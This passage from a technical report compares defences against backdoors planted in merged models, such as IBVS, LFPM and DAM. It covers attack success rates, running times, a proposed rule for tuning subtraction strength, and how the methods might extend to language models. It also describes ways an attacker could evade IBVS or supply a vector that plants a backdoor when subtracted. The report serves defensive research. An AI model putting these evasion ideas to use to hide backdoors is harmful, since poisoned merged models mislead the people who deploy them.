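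In a simplified test with five kinds of trigger, the attack success rate was between 88.86% and 100% after addition and at least 99.5% after subtraction. Clean accuracy was about 98% or higher after addition. It was between 4% and 6% after subtraction, as a user trying to make the model forget the task would want.

The subtraction results need some caution because clean accuracy after subtraction was exactly 5.70% for three of the five triggers. Three damaged models are unlikely to get the same number of pictures right by chance, and a simple explanation is that they assign every picture to one class. If that class is the attacker's target, the ASR would be close to 100% even without a trigger. Measuring how often clean pictures go to the target class would show whether this is happening. The problem is less likely for the trigger the researchers used in most tests, which overlays a pattern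 on the picture. With that trigger, clean accuracy was 4.01% and the ASR was 100%.

This result rules out defences that rely on reversing a suspect contribution, because subtracting a contributor's whole task vector could activate a backdoor that was inactive before. *BadTV* also reports that two defences designed for task arithmetic failed against the attack, mainly because they greatly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

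IBVS is different because the defender subtracts a vector of their own and still adds the contributors' vectors, so the negative backdoor in a BadTV vector stays inactive. If the defender's vector overlaps equally with both backdoors, subtracting it weakens the active one and pushes the inactive one further from working. By this reasoning, BadTV's two-sign design gives an attacker no special advantage against IBVS.

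A defender using IBVS might download a ready-made backdoor vector to subtract, because making one requires two fine-tuning runs. A malicious supplier could then provide a vector that plants a backdoor when subtracted. IBVS is safe from this attack only if the defender makes the vector or trusts whoever did.

### Whether IBVS has faced an attack of its own

Sparse backdoor vectors target merging, the adaptive attack targets LFPM, and *BadTV* targets users who may either add or subtract. None of these attacks was aimed at IBVS, so the results above show how well IBVS works against stronger attacks, but not against an attacker who tries to evade it.

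An attacker who expects IBVS can make a vector similar to the defender's, which comes from the public base model and a simple trigger, and check a backdoor against it before publishing the model. Keeping the trigger and dataset secret might not help the defender much, because IBVS works only if backdoors made with different triggers and data resemble each other. LFPM searches for its stand-in trigger in the finished merge, which the attacker doesn't have, though an attacker could imitate that process with other models.

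Whether an attacker could avoid IBVS depends on why backdoor vectors overlap. Pawlak and colleagues trace the similarity to weaknesses in the base model. If every backdoor that survives merging has to exploit the same weaknesses, an attacker can't avoid the overlap without giving up the attack. If the overlap comes from how the tested attacks were trained, or from a shared clean model in the measurements, avoiding it may be easy.

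Some measurements in *BadTV* suggest that backdoors don't have to be much alike. For pairs of backdoors trained on the same task, the correlation between their outputs ranged from −0.13 to 0.32 across five datasets. These figures are correlations between outputs, so they can't be compared directly with Pawlak and colleagues' cosines between weights, and they come from backdoors that used injected triggers. A more direct test would be to have an attacker deliberately reduce the overlap with a white-square vector, then measure how much of the ASR survives both the merge and the subtraction.

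## What the defender needs in computation, data and tuning

LFPM worked best against the strengthened attacks, but it requires far more from the defender than averaging or subtraction. The table shows what each defence requires beyond an ordinary merge. None makes the finished model larger or slower.

| Defence | Extra training | Data | What the defender must know or have | Work repeated for each merge |
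|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | None | None | Enough models for the same task | Averaging the weights |
| IBVS | Two fine-tuning runs, one clean and one with a simple trigger | Any labelled dataset | The base model | One subtraction |
| TBAR | A short fine-tuning run | About 2,000 triggered images | The trigger, or a good reconstruction of it | The fine-tuning and the search for a strength |
| Defence-Aware Merging (DAM) | A mask with one entry per weight | Unlabelled images from every merged task | The base model and all the task vectors | All of the mask training |
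| LFPM | A prompt and a whole image encoder, with at least ten passes over the data | 10,000 labelled images, from any source | The base model and the finished merge | Both training stages |
| DiffSafeMerge | None, but many runs of the model | Four or eight unlabelled images | A trusted reference model | Scoring every block |

Averaging takes very little computation, but the defender may struggle to find the models to average. It is the only one of the six defences that needs no data, provided the defender uses a fixed merging coefficient such as 1/N. A defender who tunes the coefficient for accuracy, as Ilharco and colleagues did, already has labelled images for each task and can reuse them to check a defence.

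DAM needs more data and computation as the number of tasks grows. Yang and colleagues' algorithm takes two batches of images per task at every step, and calculates the loss on each batch with and without the stand-in trigger. A six-task merge therefore needs 24 loss calculations per step. If a contributor joins or leaves, the defender has to learn the mask again.

Having labels doesn't guarantee a better defence. Yang and colleagues compared DAM with three methods that use labelled images to repair a model after merging: SAU, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Adversarial Weight Masking. With two backdoored contributors, all three left the ASR on the attacked tasks at about 73%, the same as AdaMerging with no repair. DAM, which uses no labels, had an ASR of 64.47%.

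### Measured running times

Pawlak and colleagues write that IBVS requires "almost no computation overhead", but Zhu and colleagues timed it against four trained defences and found that it was by far the slowest.

| Defence | Total time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| IBVS | 13,356.6 s (3 h 43 min) | 5.1 GB |
| SAU | 1,319.6 s (22 min) | 8.6 GB |
| LFPM | 1,152.5 s (19 min) | 10.9 GB |
| SAM | 1,085.7 s (18 min) | 4.5 GB |
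| PAM | 845.7 s (14 min) | 5.1 GB |

The two claims are compatible, because nearly all of the IBVS time goes into training the clean and backdoored models. The defender trains them once per base model and can then subtract the same vector from each later merge in seconds. LFPM has to be run from scratch for each merge. At these speeds, IBVS takes less total time from the twelfth merge onwards.

The comparison also depends on how much data each method used. Zhu and colleagues made the IBVS vector from ImageNet-1K, which has over a million training images, while LFPM used 10,000 of those images. SAM took about 121.5 seconds per pass over the smaller set. Ordinary fine-tuning should be no slower, since SAM calculates two gradients for every update. Training two models for five passes each on the 10,000 images would then take at most about 20 minutes, about as long as one LFPM run. Nobody has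 reported whether a vector made from so little data would work as well.

Reusing the vector assumes that one vector suits every merge. The ImageNet vector reduced accuracy most on house numbers and satellite images, so a defender might want a different vector for each kind of task. Each one would take two more training runs, which would cancel much of the saving from reuse.

Zhu and colleagues don't name the hardware for the timings above, but they report a second comparison of SAM and LFPM, run on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. The two comparisons probably describe the same runs, because peak memory is identical to a tenth of a megabyte. But SAM took 610.5 seconds in the second comparison and LFPM took 677.3, each exactly 475.2 seconds less than in the first. Probably only the first comparison includes the search for a stand-in trigger, which LFPM does in its first stage and whose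 result SAM also used. If so, that search takes about 40% of LFPM's running time.

LFPM took only 66.8 seconds longer than SAM over five passes but used more than twice the memory, mainly because it has to keep the backdoored merge loaded as a reference. With ViT-B/32, it still fits on a single consumer card such as the RTX 3090, which has 24 GB. Zhu and colleagues suggest using lower-precision arithmetic and low-rank adapters to reduce the memory needed.

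### Tuning against an attack nobody can see

Running time may matter less than the choice of settings, because clean accuracy alone can't show a defender whether a subtraction is strong enough.

Unlike defenders, researchers can run the attack to test their settings, which may have influenced the values they published. Zhu and colleagues could judge whether an IBVS strength of 2.0 removed enough of the backdoor only by running the attack. For LFPM, they used one mixing coefficient against BadMerging and another against LoBAM, without explaining how they chose either. A defender could at least tell which case applied, because low-rank contributions look different from fully fine-tuned ones. DAM has a similar setting, a constant that sets the weight of the perturbed images, and Yang and colleagues note that larger values favour safety over accuracy.

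One response is to judge a defence over its whole range of settings. Zhu and colleagues do this with a measure they call Path-ASR:

$$\text{Path-ASR} = \int_0^1 \text{ASR}(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Here α is the mixing coefficient, which runs from 0 (the undefended merge) to 1 (the repaired model alone). The integral is the average ASR over this range.

For example, suppose two defences have the following attack success rates.

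| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Path-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A (%) | 100 | 60 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 30.5 |
| Defence B (%) | 100 | 95 | 70 | 5 | 0 | 55 |

The last column gives the area under the straight lines joining the points. At α = 0.75 the two defences look almost equally good, but a defender who picked 0.5 would be much safer with A. Path-ASR reflects this difference. Zhu and colleagues report that, in all three groups of tasks, LFPM had the lowest Path-ASR of the defences they compared.

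The measure doesn't account for accuracy, so a defence that ruined the model at α = 0.1 could still get an excellent score. It also weights every value of α equally, including values near 0 that nobody would choose. Because the measure requires the real trigger, defenders can use it to choose between published defences but not to choose α for their own merge.

IBVS has no natural upper limit for its strength, so we have to choose a range arbitrarily to calculate a similar average. Over the strengths that Pawlak and colleagues tested, from 0 to 0.5, the average ASR of ordinary BadMerging works out at about 69% on ImageNet100 and 21% on CIFAR100, compared with 84% and 27% without the defence. A defender who picked a strength at random from that range would get only modest protection.

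### A rule for choosing the strength

A defender who can't see the attacker's backdoor can plant one of their own and tune the defence against it. The rule below is this report's own suggestion and is untested.

1. Decide how much clean accuracy any one task may lose, such as one point. A cap on the average would let one task fail badly.
2. Train an extra model with a backdoor whose trigger and target class are known. Add it to a copy of the merge, with the coefficient an ordinary contributor would get.
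3. Subtract the defence vector from the copy at several strengths, and measure the test backdoor's ASR and the clean accuracy each time.
4. Discard every strength that breaks the accuracy cap. From the rest, choose the lowest strength at which the test trigger works no more often than it does on a merge without the test model. If there isn't one, treat the subtraction as having failed.
5. Apply the chosen strength to the real merge, leaving out the test model, and check accuracy again.

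A defender without labels can still apply the cap by comparing the predictions of the defended and undefended merges. If the two agree on 99% of images, their accuracies can't differ by more than one percentage point.

Suppose the test gives these invented results, and the trigger works 3% of the time on a merge without the test model.

| Strength | Test ASR (%) | Largest accuracy loss on any task (points) |
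|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 |

With a cap of one point, the rule gives 0.6. With a cap of half a point, the strongest subtraction allowed is 0.4, which leaves the test backdoor working a quarter of the time, so the defender would need another defence.

The published results suggest that the rule would often fail. In Pawlak and colleagues' ImageNet100 merge, every strength they tried keeps accuracy within one point, but the attack still works at least half the time. In Zhu and colleagues' main six-task merge, a strength of 2.0 far exceeds the cap and still doesn't stop BadMerging. A defender would still benefit from learning this before relying on the defence.

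The test backdoor has to survive merging for the test to be useful. A BadNets trigger is the easiest to make, but it hardly ever works in a ten-model average, so the rule would choose a strength of zero. Even ordinary BadMerging can be a misleading test, because it fails in some merges where Pawlak and colleagues' combined vectors succeed. A strong test attack therefore takes at least one more training run, and possibly several. After that, the defender can try different strengths without any training and can reuse the test model for later merges from the same base.

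### Why success on the test may not carry over

The main risk is that the attacker's backdoor needs a stronger subtraction than the test backdoor. As before, the strength needed is $a/c$, where $a$ is the amount of the backdoor vector in the merge and $c$ is the cosine between the backdoor vector and the defender's vector.

Suppose the test backdoor has $a = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, so that a subtraction strength of 0.2 removes it. The attacker's backdoor is twice as strong and overlaps half as much, with $a = 0.2$ and $c = 0.25$. Subtracting at 0.2 leaves 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is three quarters of the attacker's backdoor. Removing all of it would take a subtraction strength of 0.8.

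In Pawlak and colleagues' CIFAR100 tests, the strength that cut ordinary BadMerging's ASR to 11% left 47% when the attacker had combined three vectors.

The defender can also make the test too easy by accident. Using the same clean model for the defence vector and the test backdoor would inflate their overlap, and using the white-square trigger for both would inflate it even more. The test backdoor should have its own training run, a different kind of trigger and a different target class.

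The defender would do better to use several dissimilar test backdoors than one, and choose a strength that stops all of them. But an attacker who knows this rule can also run it, and keep changing the backdoor until it survives the chosen strength. The test is more reliable for rejecting a defence than for approving one. A subtraction that can't remove the defender's own test backdoor is unlikely to remove an attacker's.

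### Which kinds of model the evidence covers

Most of the evidence for methods that edit or retrain a merged model comes from CLIP image classifiers. Pawlak et al., Zhu et al. and Yang et al. all used ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and only Pawlak et al. also used ConvNeXt. DiffSafeMerge covers small image generators. Averaging has the broadest support, since Arora et al. tested it on language models from BERT to Mistral-7B, and Chen et al. tested it on newer ones in 2026.

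The closest evidence for subtraction in language models is QVec's success on Gemma-2B, which involved quantization rather than merging.

To use IBVS on a language model, the defender could replace the white square with a rare string of letters, but would also have to choose what the backdoor does. An image classifier's backdoor picks a class, while a language model's might insert a phrase, refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. A vector made from a backdoor with one of these behaviours may not weaken backdoors with the others. Clean accuracy would also be harder to check, because a general-purpose model has no short list of tasks to test it on.

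The defender would also need more memory and computation. A model with 7 billion weights is roughly 80 times the size of ViT-B/32's image encoder, and at two bytes per weight its backdoor vector would take up 14 GB. Subtracting that vector would still be quick, but DAM would need a mask with 7 billion entries, and LFPM would have to train one 7-billion-weight model while keeping another in memory. DAM and LFPM would also need new training objectives for open-ended text, since DAM measures confidence over a fixed list of classes and LFPM trains on class labels.
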